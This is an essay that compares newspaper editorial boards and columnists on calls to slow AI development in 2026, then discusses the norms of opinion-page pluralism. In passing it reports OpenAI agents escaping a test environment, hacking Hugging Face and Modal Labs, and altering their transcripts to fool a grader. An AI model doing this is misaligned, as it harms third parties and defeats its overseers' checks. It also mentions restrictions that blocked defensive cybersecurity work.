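Columnists at the same paper can also contradict each other, as two at the Los Angeles Times do. Writing from Sacramento soon after Trump's post, Anita Chabria insisted in *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* that concern about AI is "not a hoax" and not a marketing ploy by companies preparing to sell shares. Michael Hiltzik, the paper's business columnist, comes close to calling part of that concern a marketing ploy. The line beneath the headline of his column doubting that AI will cause human extinction says that fears of a future apocalypse distract people from present harms, "just as its promoters hope".

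Chabria described three camps. One wants to roll back AI, another wants companies and countries to cooperate and write rules as they go, and the third wants everyone to accelerate and see what happens. Citing a paper by the research organisation Rand, she wrote that people's choice depends largely on how near the danger feels, how feasible it seems to control AI's development, and how much they can count on others to cooperate. This explains why the camps don't follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, made similar arguments for slowing down at the same conference.

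She gave Trump credit for one fair point, that it would be disastrous if China trained a superintelligence to favour authoritarian rule, but she thought he was wasting the short time available. She argued that "Congress can't fix this" because regulation would take years of work and its national security side belongs to the president. That claim goes further than her evidence. She reported that Congress was divided and heavily lobbied, which makes a law unlikely this year, but a Congress that agreed could require testing without the president's enthusiasm and could override a veto.

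In the L.A. Times, Hiltzik argued that controlling AI's dangers should start with enforcing existing laws. He cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that product liability and other long-standing laws already apply to AI companies. He also quoted Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, who said that when somebody says damage was unintentional, investigators normally find out what happened.

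Hiltzik distrusts most of the new arrangements. The leading companies had just signed a White House accord that asked them to set up internal controls and safety teams, hire outside auditors and form board committees. He called it pure self-regulation. OpenAI wanted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be the main American regulator. Hiltzik feared that the centre would become a tool of the industry, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium on AI standards run by the centre's parent agency. Liccardo's plan in The Washington Post had given the same centre the leading role.

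The two columnists therefore disagree about the danger and about where to begin. Existing law works well against the danger Hiltzik describes, because a company whose model hacks a hospital can be sued and will take more care next time. But no lawsuit can compensate people for the kind of danger Chabria describes, a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. Hiltzik's own examples of mining and stock market rules that came only after the damage also count against relying on lawsuits. The two do agree about the industry. Chabria wrote that even the companies clamouring for rules want only the ones they choose, which is Hiltzik's main argument.

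It is unclear whether the paper's editorial board has taken a position on catastrophic AI risk, so neither columnist can be said to contradict it. If the board is as alarmed as the one in Dublin, Hiltzik's column on extinction might supply the missing reverse case of a sceptical columnist at a paper with an alarmed board.

Under its opinion pieces, including both columns, the paper runs a feature called Insights, in which an AI system supplied by the company Perplexity summarises the argument and offers other points of view. According to a notice, the editorial staff don't write or edit it. The alternatives to Chabria's argument about the danger of AI therefore came from an AI system, and nobody at the paper had adopted them.

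### Philadelphia and Long Island

In September the Korea Times printed an unsigned editorial about American politics, *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead*. The last line shows that it came from the Philadelphia Inquirer, which distributed it through the Tribune Content Agency, so the position is the Inquirer board's.

The Inquirer's board opened with the AI executives' "cry for help". It acknowledged that some people think fears of an apocalypse are overblown, but replied that AI also threatens power grids, financial systems and the job market. It distrusted the companies because of what social media had done to mental health and democracy. It considered Trump the biggest obstacle, as he had rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. The board was much less clear about what a good leader should do than about who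 was failing to lead, but it praised King Charles III for planning to bring executives and officials together, and mentioned independent auditors and global rules among Amodei's proposals.

The board wrongly attributed to Coxon the estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, which came from Hubinger, and wrote that Geoffrey Hinton left Google "last year", when he left in 2023. Neither error changes its position, but they suggest how quickly a general-interest board had to form a view on an unfamiliar subject. Its argument is also weak where it says that nothing prevents the developers from hitting the brakes themselves if their fears are real. A few lines later, it says that getting competing companies and China to agree is one of the big challenges, and that difficulty is a large part of what prevents a developer from stopping alone.

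The Philadelphia Inquirer columnist Will Bunch had written about AI in February, in *Is AI’s authoritarianism a bigger threat than Trump’s?* Bunch is on the left, but like Noonan that month, he was reacting to Matt Shumer's essay. His column covered lost jobs, the decline of creative work, data centres and the damage AI might do in schools. He wanted society to encourage good uses, such as diagnosing the sick, and to regulate or ban those that make life worse.

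Bunch gave the catastrophic risk one sentence, asking whether he had mentioned "the whole 'robots take over the world' scenario". He and his board both distrust the technology companies and want the government to do more, but a claim that they agree should have to pass the same test as a claim that they conflict. His column appeared seven months before the editorial and mostly answered a different question, so one can say only that a reader could accept both.

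Newsday's columnist has a clear position, but its board's is unknown. In *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, Dobie (2026) responded on December 6 to a new appeal by the heads of AI companies for government limits. He found it close to depraved to admit that one's work could harm humanity and refuse to stop unless everybody else stops too, but he concluded that the public should listen to the executives anyway. He listed measures they had proposed to Congress, including independent audits, limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and government power to block unsafe releases.

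Michael Dobie also set the appeal alongside earlier warnings. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons could end the human race, and in 1962 Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring*. Dobie was more cautious than the New York Times board about what the nuclear case proves, writing that treaties and the fear of mutual destruction have managed the threat "so far."

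A note under the column identifies Dobie as a retired member of the Newsday editorial board. He once helped decide the paper's positions and now speaks only for himself, but a reader could easily take the note as a sign that the board agrees with him. It might, and an editorial from late 2026 would show whether it does.

### The outlets compared

National Review was the clear sceptic among the boards quoted in September. According to The Week, its editors conceded that the executives might know of troubling developments they hadn't revealed, but suspected that a government slowdown would entrench Amodei's and Altman's companies "as virtual utilities" and let China pull ahead. If any of its columnists wanted a pause, National Review would be a second case like the Journal's.

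Examples of alarmed boards with sceptical columnists may be scarce partly because columnists who fear an AI catastrophe have a more urgent reason to write about it than those who find the idea silly. Alarming pieces also spread further, through reprints and roundups, and are easier to find.

In the table, "not established" means that no editorial on the question has been found. The board may still have published one, and ruling that out would require checking all its editorials.

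| Outlet | Board | Columnist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | Against more regulation; plays down the larger fears (May 2026) | Noonan: alarmed, with changing remedies | Mild conflict over the danger; probable but unproven over the remedy |
| The Washington Post | Against a data-centre ban and slowing AI with China (spring 2026) | None identified on catastrophic risk | No divergence shown |
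| The Washington Times | Not established | Morici, possibly not on staff: leave most regulation to competition | No valid pair |
| The Irish Times | For a pause and international rules (September 2026) | None of its own identified | Alarmed half of a reverse case |
| The Indian Express | For compulsory outside evaluators and global cooperation (September 2026) | None identified | Alarmed half of a reverse case |
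| Financial Times | For action by companies and governments (September 2026) | Thornhill: stronger safeguards; Wolf: slow down | Agreement |
| The New York Times | Government can and should restrain AI (September 2026) | Friedman: slow AI until control is sure | Agreement, with the board more hopeful |
| Los Angeles Times | Not established | Chabria: the danger is real; Hiltzik: bots alone won't end humanity | The columnists disagree with each other |
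| The Philadelphia Inquirer | The danger is real and Trump is failing to lead (September 2026) | Bunch: regulate or ban harmful uses (February 2026) | Compatible, but on different questions and seven months apart |
| Newsday | Not established | Dobie: heed the executives' appeal for limits | No comparison possible yet |
| National Review | Suspicious of executives who ask for regulation (September 2026) | None identified | Sceptical half of a case like the Journal's |

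## Where the arguments part: the danger, the remedy and trust in the companies

National Review's September 2026 editorial opposed having the government slow AI development but did not deny that AI might be dangerous. In the passages The Week quoted, the magazine distrusted "early movers who call for government regulation". It feared losing ground to China and turning Amodei's and Altman's companies into something like utilities, which accept government supervision in exchange for a protected place in the market.

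An alarmed columnist could accept much of this and still want a slowdown. We can find where the two sides disagree by breaking each argument into its premises, though few writers state them all.

### The case for slowing down

1. The companies building the most advanced AI say they cannot reliably control it.
2. A bad enough loss of control would be irreversible.
3. Competition prevents any one company from stopping alone.
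4. Only governments can bind all the companies.
5. Therefore governments should act before the harm happens.

Some sceptics doubt the companies' warnings without accusing them of lying. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thought the insiders were sincere but saw no reason for others to believe them. He said that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, which has long-standing ideas of its own about superintelligence. If so, their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it looks. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists had hardly asked why people who build AI should be authorities on human extinction.

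That is a good objection to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, and to the 70% that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave for a future without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, because nobody has a method for calculating such numbers. But the premise is only about control, and developers have special knowledge of that because they run the tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment, and they hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that they also altered the transcripts of their own activity to fool the automated grader. These incidents show a failure of control, but they are far from showing that such a failure could wipe out humanity.

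Irreversibility can also be an argument for speed. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, quoted Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on the danger of losing the lead to China. The United States could always have caught up with the Soviet Union by building more missiles, but better AI helps build still better AI, so a country that falls behind might never catch up. (Thiessen was on the same side as the Post's board, which had attacked cooperation with China in April.)

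Brose's argument depends on AI improving itself very quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave AI's recent acceleration as the first of his two reasons for slowing down. Anyone who accepts Thiessen's reason for racing therefore accepts much of Amodei's reason for fearing the race. They would still have to decide which irreversible loss is worse and which is more likely.

Vice President JD Vance replied to the premise about competition by arguing that the companies already have the power to prevent bad outcomes, and that anyone building Frankenstein's monster should stop. OpenAI did pause its training after the break-ins, according to Axios, so a company can stop for a while. But if one AI company stops for good, it loses its business and its rivals carry on, so the public is hardly safer. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this point in the summer's petition,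 "Pacing the Frontier".

The New Republic pointed out that Amodei's wish for government support was a polite way of admitting that antitrust law forbids rival companies to agree on limits. It concluded that government should set the standards, in consultation with companies, academics and public interest groups.

A government can bind companies only within its jurisdiction, though, and it may act too late. China rejected the September appeal as a "Cold War tactic", a phrase in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Governments are also slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* observed that nearly three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of SB 53, a fairly light California transparency law. This was a criticism of Amodei, who had wanted transparency laws first and stricter ones later while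 predicting "powerful AI" within a year or two. The delay is a reason to start early, but it also suggests that binding rules could come too late.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow unless acting early also does less harm than it is likely to prevent. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two of safety research support that premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Mowshowitz, who is more worried, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, a year or two might not be enough.

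### The case for waiting

1. Past alarms about new technologies were mostly wrong.
2. Companies that ask for regulation gain from it.
3. Regulation delays AI's benefits and favours China.
4. Therefore governments should wait for demonstrated harm.

In the editorial passages that The Week quoted, National Review bases its argument on the companies' self-interest and on China. It doesn't say there that government should wait for harm. Other writers make the argument from past alarms.

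Adam Thierer argued in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control. In *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses* (2026), McGarry listed earlier alarms about the printing press and the typewriter, along with John Maynard Keynes's worry in the 1930s about "technological unemployment". He added that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, and that hospitals now employ record numbers of them.

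These examples were chosen because the alarms proved false. A fair list would include warnings that came true, such as those about black lung, a disease of coal miners. Doctors identified it in the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not begin to oversee coal dust until 1969, according to the L.A. Times. Nobody seems to have counted how many alarms proved true and how many proved false.

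Even if 19 of every 20 past alarms were false, a new one would have a one-in-twenty chance of being right, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The record of past alarms is even less useful for judging the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that came true.

*Artificially incautious* (2026), an article from The Economist, noted that moral panics about new technology are common but that inventors rarely join them, whereas AI's inventors have. It considered it even stranger that they were still developing the technology.

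A forecaster's own past predictions are more relevant than the history of the typewriter. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalled that in 2019, when Amodei was research director of OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization," the article remarked. But the fears it listed were of fake news, impersonation and spam, so the remark rebuts a prediction that OpenAI had not made.

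Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) had a better example. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of computer code within months, but later that year the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the share at about 50%. By June 2026, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's own code. Anthropic probably uses its coding model more than most companies do, but the forecast still looks more late than wrong. The delay is a reason to doubt Amodei's dates, including his warning that a swarm of AI agents might within a year be able to take over the internet, but it is weaker evidence against the dangers themselves.

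**Who gains from regulation.** Political scientists call it regulatory capture when regulated companies shape regulation to their own advantage. *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline, or trunk carrier, in 40 years.

The American Conservative developed the charge most fully. It compared Amodei's plan to the trade associations that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression to keep prices high, and to the railway companies' lobbying for published rates so that no member of their cartel could secretly undercut the others. It argued that embedded evaluators would likewise let AI companies check on each other. Since those companies lose money in an expensive race, they would also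 gain from an agreement to spend less. It also argued that the evaluators might not be independent. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The American Conservative warned that heavy rules would strangle new companies, but its own comparison weakens that warning. It noted that Swope's plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, and compared this to rules for "frontier" companies. Rules limited to frontier companies would leave most start-ups alone. They would mainly burden a company that had grown large enough to challenge Anthropic, which would still harm competition, but much more narrowly.

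A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, days after filing to sell shares, Anthropic suggested a slowdown, and that critics accuse it of "doom marketing". Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources. The same caution applies to Brose's advice against slowing down, because his company sells AI systems to the military.

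Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to a particular remedy. The New Republic accepted that Amodei's proposals would favour Anthropic, and thought his comparison of embedded evaluators to bank regulators unfortunate because bankers are good at capturing their regulators. But it argued that this is an objection to faulty regulation, not to regulation itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs a smaller AI company, Cohere, had called the plan "a cartel by any other name" but then proposed independent testing himself. He would have had good reason to oppose testing if it could only protect his larger rivals.

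**Benefits and China.** Amodei made the case about delayed benefits as movingly as any of his opponents. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of each year of delay. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. That shows an industry can survive regulation, but anyone who supports slowing down still has to weigh the deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe. Safeguards can also hinder people defending against cyberattacks. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the July attack because Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions blocked the work, so the company turned to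 the openly available model GLM.

The objection about China depends on how long a slowdown lasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese laboratories were six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It compared them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because they train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from theft. If following puts Chinese companies six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold back their models for six months longer, the Chinese companies have six months' less American progress to learn from and the gap may hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead, but probably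 not eliminate it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, reached a similar conclusion based on a different US advantage. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so it could run its research below full speed while continuing to use AI widely.

Both estimates depend on China remaining short of chips. They make the objection much weaker against Amodei's year or two than against a pause of several years by the United States alone, which could outlast a 14-month lead.

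**Waiting for harm.** The advice to wait for harm before passing a law depends on what counts as harm. The condition has already been met if break-ins at two companies count, while waiting for mass death would mean acting too late to save those who died. A sceptic could choose something in between, such as a power cut caused by an AI system, but would have to name it in advance. Otherwise, every incident could be dismissed as too small. Blaze Media asked Coxon, who is on the other side, to specify which decisions had endangered people, what evidence showed it and which safeguards would help. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who wants a law before harm occurs.

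### The step at which they separate

Of the columnists, Noonan in September 2026 best fits the case for slowing down. She feared AI and didn't trust the companies making it to decide what to do about it. National Review's editors distrusted the companies too, but for them this was a reason to oppose a regulator, which they thought the companies could use to their own advantage.

They also don't clearly disagree about control, since the editors allowed that something troubling might have happened. They disagree about whether governments should bind all the companies just because only governments can. Someone can believe that only the government could stop the race and still prefer the race. The Journal's board also disagreed with Noonan earlier in the argument, because it played down the larger fears.

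This suggests that alarmed columnists and sceptical boards may differ less about AI than about the competence of government. Some conservative commentary supports this hypothesis. Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), whose columnist admitted to being far from understanding AI, argued against slowing it on the basis of long experience of Washington and Ronald Reagan's joke about the government arriving to help. That argument can't depend on a judgment about the technology. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) accepted that AI has dangers and may need some regulation, but didn't want "unelected bureaucrats" in charge.

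PJ Media, however, feared that the government would control AI too well. It repeated the investor Marc Andreessen's account of meetings at which Biden administration officials said they would wrap two or three big companies in a "government cocoon", and it compared the result to a network of cameras that records everyone's movements. More expertise in government would address the worry that officials will fail, but not this fear.

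Other evidence counts against the hypothesis:

- National Review's objection about China applies to any American slowdown, including one that companies ran themselves or that a brilliant agency enforced.
- A speaker on National Review's podcast The Editors expected "major accidents" from AI but no apocalypse, and thought it was time to be bullish. That is a disagreement about AI.
- The American Conservative published both the attack on Amodei's "cartel" and, in September, The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, which argued that people who distrust swift and radical change should be especially wary of AI. Two writers for one conservative magazine reached opposite conclusions, partly because they judged the danger differently.
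- The Philadelphia Inquirer's board, in the editorial that The Korea Times reprinted, trusted neither the companies nor the Trump administration and still wanted safeguards. Its complaint was about one president, though, so it may have more faith in government generally.

The hypothesis fits part of National Review's editorial but explains the wider disagreement poorly. People's views of the danger seem to affect whether they want AI to slow down, and their views of government affect whom they would trust to slow it. A sceptical board could show what it disagrees about by saying whether it would support a pause that the companies agreed and enforced without government officials. If it would, the disagreement is mainly about government, and otherwise it is about AI or China.

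### Doctrine and changes of mind

Boards and columnists may also disagree because their jobs differ. A board is expected to be consistent with its past editorials, while a columnist who changes her mind can write a column about it. No study seems to have tested this explanation on AI.

One columnist has described such a change. PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026) reports "reluctantly coming to the conclusion" that a slowdown or even a pause might be necessary. The columnist still had little faith in government, predicting that Congress would stifle AI early in its development and that federal agencies would take years to write a mass of rules, and hoped the companies would act first. No editorial board appears to have published a similar account of how it changed its mind about AI, or why it didn't.

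If the explanation is right, boards' views should stay steady, whether or not they are sceptical. The contrast between the Irish Times board and Noonan fits this, but Noonan also wrote about AI far more often than most boards did, so she had more chances to change her view.

Individual writers can also be loyal to a doctrine without an editorial board requiring it. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a signed post for National Review, Rothman (2026) compared people alarmed about AI to the campaigners who wanted to halt the nuclear arms race in the 1980s. He quoted the columnist Charles Krauthammer's judgment that a freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity", an argument conservatives already knew from the Reagan years.

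Writing for an institution does not always make people cautious, either. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, answered Amodei's essay within two days in an unsigned editorial, *Hey Dario* (2026). Its editors told him to "shut up and dribble", a taunt that a Fox News host had once aimed at the basketball player LeBron James, and suggested he was the most annoying chief executive in the country.

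A better test would follow writers who have written both columns and editorials. Michael Dobie of Newsday would be a good subject, but nobody outside the paper can tell which of its old editorials he wrote.

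## What opinion-page pluralism allows

Opinion-page pluralism is the practice of publishing views that conflict with each other and with the paper's own editorials. WGBH's *No, the New York Times shouldn't have published Tom Cotton's ugly little screed* (2020) observed that American opinion pages traditionally carry a range of political views. The papers' rules mostly concern how a writer argues, not which side the writer takes. Peggy Noonan broke no rule when she asked for an AI pause in a paper whose board distrusts AI regulation.

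### What the rules say

Papers publish more detailed rules for guest essays than for staff columns. The Los Angeles Times' *Op-Ed, explained* tells readers that op-eds don't reflect the opinion of the newspaper, its owners or its board, and that "almost no subject is off-limits". *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* says that guest essays often challenge the paper's newsroom, columnists and editorials "by design". It discourages essays that mainly respond to another opinion piece and directs their writers to the letters page.

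Maher (2023) reported in *New York Times opinion editor* that Kathleen Kingsbury, the Times opinion editor, requires any piece to be accurate, to come from an author with no conflict of interest, and to avoid what the editors consider hate speech. When Maher asked about pieces advocating violence, Kingsbury said her gut reaction was to refuse them, but added that the editorial board had supported wars.

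To meet the accuracy test, guest writers give the Times an annotated copy with a source for every factual assertion. Fact-checkers examine figures, dates and sweeping claims, such as that a country is among the world's most corrupt. If they can't verify a fact, the paper won't publish it. Kingsbury told CJR that her section asks both columnists and guest writers to let the people they criticise respond, though the response doesn't always appear in the piece.

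Staff columnists used to have much more freedom from editors. According to the blog post *NYT editor described columnists* (2021), A.G. Sulzberger said at a meeting that Ashley Feinberg reported in 2018 that columnists weren't heavily edited and that the Times had no fact-checkers. By 2023 the opinion section had more than a dozen fact-checkers. Paul Krugman wrote in The Contrarian's *Departing the New York Times* that for most of his time at the paper his drafts went straight to a copy editor, but in 2024 three levels of editors worked on them and sometimes rewrote them substantially. He thought the rewrites toned down his arguments and added false balance.

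Paul Krugman's editor, Patrick Healy, denied censoring him or changing his meaning, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Paul Krugman on Leaving the New York Times* (2025). Krugman agreed that the paper had published nothing without his approval, and three other columnists, including Thomas Friedman, noticed no change in 2024.

Krugman also wrote that the Times banned its opinion writers from criticising the media. A columnist under such a ban could oppose the board's position on AI but might not be able to name the editorial and explain what was wrong with it. Readers would then see two conflicting opinions but no debate between them.

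Columnists also have less freedom outside the paper than in it. The Times handbook, excerpted in The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* (2024), covers both news and opinion staff. It gives opinion writers more leeway to speak publicly, but forbids staff to lend their names to campaigns when that might cast doubt on the paper's neutrality. A Times columnist can use a column to call for an AI pause, but signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter would probably have broken that rule.

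Papers don't always enforce their rules on conflicts of interest. Two Times columnists wrote for years without disclosing that they worked for a group that the Gates Foundation heavily funds, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They later asked the Times to add disclosures to several old columns, but in 2020 the paper said this wasn't a priority. It eventually added them to at least four columns. By the same standard, a columnist who owns shares in an AI company or takes money from an AI safety charity should disclose it in any column about pausing AI development.

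### Three freedoms

People who defend or attack a columnist's freedom often run together three different things.

| What the column contradicts | Usual rule | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's editorials | Allowed | The board opposes new rules and a columnist wants a pause |
| The paper's news reporting | Allowed, though reporters may object | The newsroom treats a break-in by an AI agent as serious and a columnist calls it trivial |
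| Established fact | Not allowed, and the paper should correct it | A columnist writes that no AI model has ever escaped from a test environment |

The freedom to contradict the paper's reporting causes the most trouble inside newspapers. The 280 Journal journalists who complained to their publisher in 2020 wrote that opinion pieces "often make assertions that are contradicted by WSJ reporting". Their letter, which the newsletter Indignity published, included the example of a Mike Pence op-ed whose headline denied a second wave of coronavirus, more than a week after the newsroom had reported rising cases in California and other states. Bradley Hope, a former Journal reporter, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Breaking Right* (2021) that op-eds don't go through the standards team, which questions every word of a news story.

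But reporters can be wrong too. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Times newsroom prominently reported unproven claims about Iraqi weapons, while Krugman wrote columns arguing that the case for war had collapsed. He was right, and a rule that columnists must accept the newsroom's reporting would have kept his columns out of the paper. An editor therefore has good reason to check a column that conflicts with the paper's reporting, but not to refuse it because of that conflict.

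### George Will and the sea ice

The rule against contradicting established fact is harder to apply when a columnist draws a strange conclusion from real data. On February 15, 2009, The Washington Post published a column by George Will mocking predictions of environmental disaster. He wrote that, according to a research centre at the University of Illinois, global sea ice levels "now equal those of 1979".

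According to The American Prospect, the centre replied that global sea ice had covered 16.79 million square kilometres on February 15, 1979, and 15.45 million on the same day in 2009. The area had shrunk by about 8%. Will had relied on a January 1 blog post that compared the ice at the end of 2008 with the 1979 level.

The Post had checked the column. Andrew Alexander, the Post's ombudsman, described the process in Star Tribune's *A heated controversy over Will's warming column* (2009). Will's assistant supplied about 20 links, an employee of the column's syndicate reviewed every one, and the Post's op-ed editor reviewed the sources again. But Alexander found that nobody had called the centre before publication, and that an editor first contacted it nine days after readers began demanding a correction. He wrote that columnists may choose the facts that help their case, but they "aren't free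 to distort them".

Fred Hiatt, the editorial page editor, defended Will. He told Curtis Brainard of the Columbia Journalism Review that a columnist may draw inferences that most scientists reject, and that critics should "debate him" instead of asking the paper to silence him. Hiatt also said he did not share Will's view, and that the Post's editorials called the evidence of climate change alarming enough to justify major policy changes. The Post therefore had an alarmed editorial board and a sceptical columnist, a combination that no paper has yet clearly had on AI.

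The Post printed a column by the science writer Chris Mooney and a letter from the head of the World Meteorological Organization setting out Will's errors, but did not print a correction, according to National Geographic's *George Will's Crack Fact-Checkers Continue Their Nap*. Within a week of the letter, Will repeated a claim about global temperatures that the organization's head had called a misinterpretation, Brainard noted in the Columbia Journalism Review.

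Others at the Post were free to disagree with Will. Tom Toles, a cartoonist who sat on the editorial board, criticised Will's columns, according to Media Matters' *New sea ice data further bury George Will's global warming credibility* (2009). Two Post reporters contradicted Will by name in a news story, but they too erred, citing the loss of Arctic ice when he had written about ice worldwide, as Brainard pointed out in another article for the Columbia Journalism Review.

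Hiatt was right that Will could doubt the consensus on climate change, but the Post should have corrected Will's sentence about sea ice, because the amount of ice in February 2009 is a matter of measurement.

Columns about AI also mix claims that editors can check with forecasts they can't. An editor can confirm that Evan Hubinger, not Jacob Coxon, put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Nobody can yet check whether Hubinger's estimate is right, and editors have no more basis for correcting a columnist who puts the chance near zero.

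Editors can still check the evidence behind a forecast. Will's claim was wrong partly because a comparison that held at the end of December no longer held in February. Findings about what AI can't do also go out of date quickly, so a columnist who cites one should give its date. Editors can also call the source. If a columnist used Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic effects to dismiss the risk of extinction, an editor could ask him whether it supports that conclusion.

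Columnists can also return to their forecasts. In July 2022 the Times published a series in which eight of its columnists revisited their wrong predictions and bad advice (AllSides, *Eight Times Opinion columnists revisit their incorrect predictions and bad advice*). The same exercise would suit columns that predict what AI will do by a particular year.

### Senator Cotton's essay

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the Times published "Send In the Troops", a guest essay by Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, that called for "an overwhelming show of force" to disperse and detain lawbreakers. Dozens of Times employees tweeted that publishing it put the paper's Black staff in danger. The union representing many of them accepted that the opinion section should print diverse opinions but called this choice irresponsible, according to Salon's *After Tom Cotton's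 "Send in the Troops" op-ed* (2020).

James Bennet, the editorial page editor, at first defended the essay, saying that readers needed to see the arguments of people in a position to set policy and that an argument's danger was one reason to debate it in public. He later admitted that he had not read the essay before it ran. He resigned within days, and the publisher cited "a significant breakdown in our editing processes", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020).

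The Times attached a long editors' note to the essay, which Nico copied in *NYT Editors Show How Op-Eds Get Made*. The editors called Cotton's basic arguments a newsworthy part of the debate but concluded that the paper should not have published the essay. They gave several reasons:

- Cotton presented unproven allegations about the role of left-wing radicals as fact. The Times itself had debunked a claim of this kind that week, according to Nieman Lab (2020).
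- He overstated the case in writing that police officers "bore the brunt" of the violence, and a paraphrase about a "constitutional duty" appeared as a quotation.
- The tone was needlessly harsh in places.
- The headline was incendiary, and the Times had written it.
- The paper gave readers too little context.

Editors could have fixed all these problems without changing what Cotton wanted the government to do. A commentary published by KVIA argued that the role of radicals was still open to debate, and asked since when overstatement had been a fatal flaw in advocacy. The second point is fair, because a ban on overstatement would rule out much of what opinion pages print. The editors' note is easiest to understand as a judgment about stakes. They wrote that the essay needed the highest scrutiny because the subject was a matter of life and death, the author was influential and the steps he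 proposed were grave.

Many columns about AI would meet at least two of those conditions. Editors should closely check both a column that calls for a worldwide ban and one that tells governments to ignore a danger to everyone. They can't demand proof of the forecasts, because then neither column could run, but they can ask for proof of the events the forecasts are based on, such as what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. They should also make sure that headlines don't turn a columnist's "could" into "will".

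Cotton's essay is also a guide to which calls for force a paper may print. He wanted the government to use soldiers, not readers to attack someone. A column asking governments to enforce a halt to AI training, even by military means, would be similar, and a paper could print it after careful editing. The paper should refuse a column that urged readers to shoot at the homes of people who support data centres.

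The affair involved a guest essay, but it also changed how the Times treats its staff columnists. The paper said it would expand fact-checking and publish fewer op-eds, according to Talking Points Memo's *NYT Declares Cotton’s Warlike Op-Ed Against Protests ‘Did Not Meet Our Standards’*. Kingsbury, who succeeded Bennet, acknowledged that the paper had edited columnists more heavily since then.

### The case for pluralism

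1. Readers judge better when they meet opposing views.
2. A paper can publish a view without endorsing it.
3. Columnists are worth reading because they are independent.
4. Therefore papers should publish columnists who contradict the editorial board.

Bennet relied on the claim about readers when he defended Cotton's essay. He said the section's purpose was "not to tell you what to think, but to help you think for yourself", according to MediaPost's *NYT Opinions Editor Resigns Over 'Send In The Troops' Op-Ed*. In an editorial about a Donald Trump letter printed in the Journal, The Harvard Crimson (2021) objected that readers don't fact-check what they read and trust journalists to do it for them. It added that following a false statement with a true one does not fully undo the false one's effect on readers.

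Opposing views can help only the readers who see both. The Journal's journalists gave an example in their 2020 letter. The op-ed "The Myth of Systemic Police Racism" was one of the paper's most-read articles that June, with 1.7 million readers coming from Google alone. Three weeks later, the section published an op-ed by a Harvard researcher who complained that people had misused his work to make that argument. His op-ed drew far fewer readers, and many of them may not have known what he was answering because it didn't link to the earlier piece. An opinion page can be balanced over a month and still show most of its online readers only one side. Editors could reduce this problem by linking a column on AI to the board's editorial on the same question.

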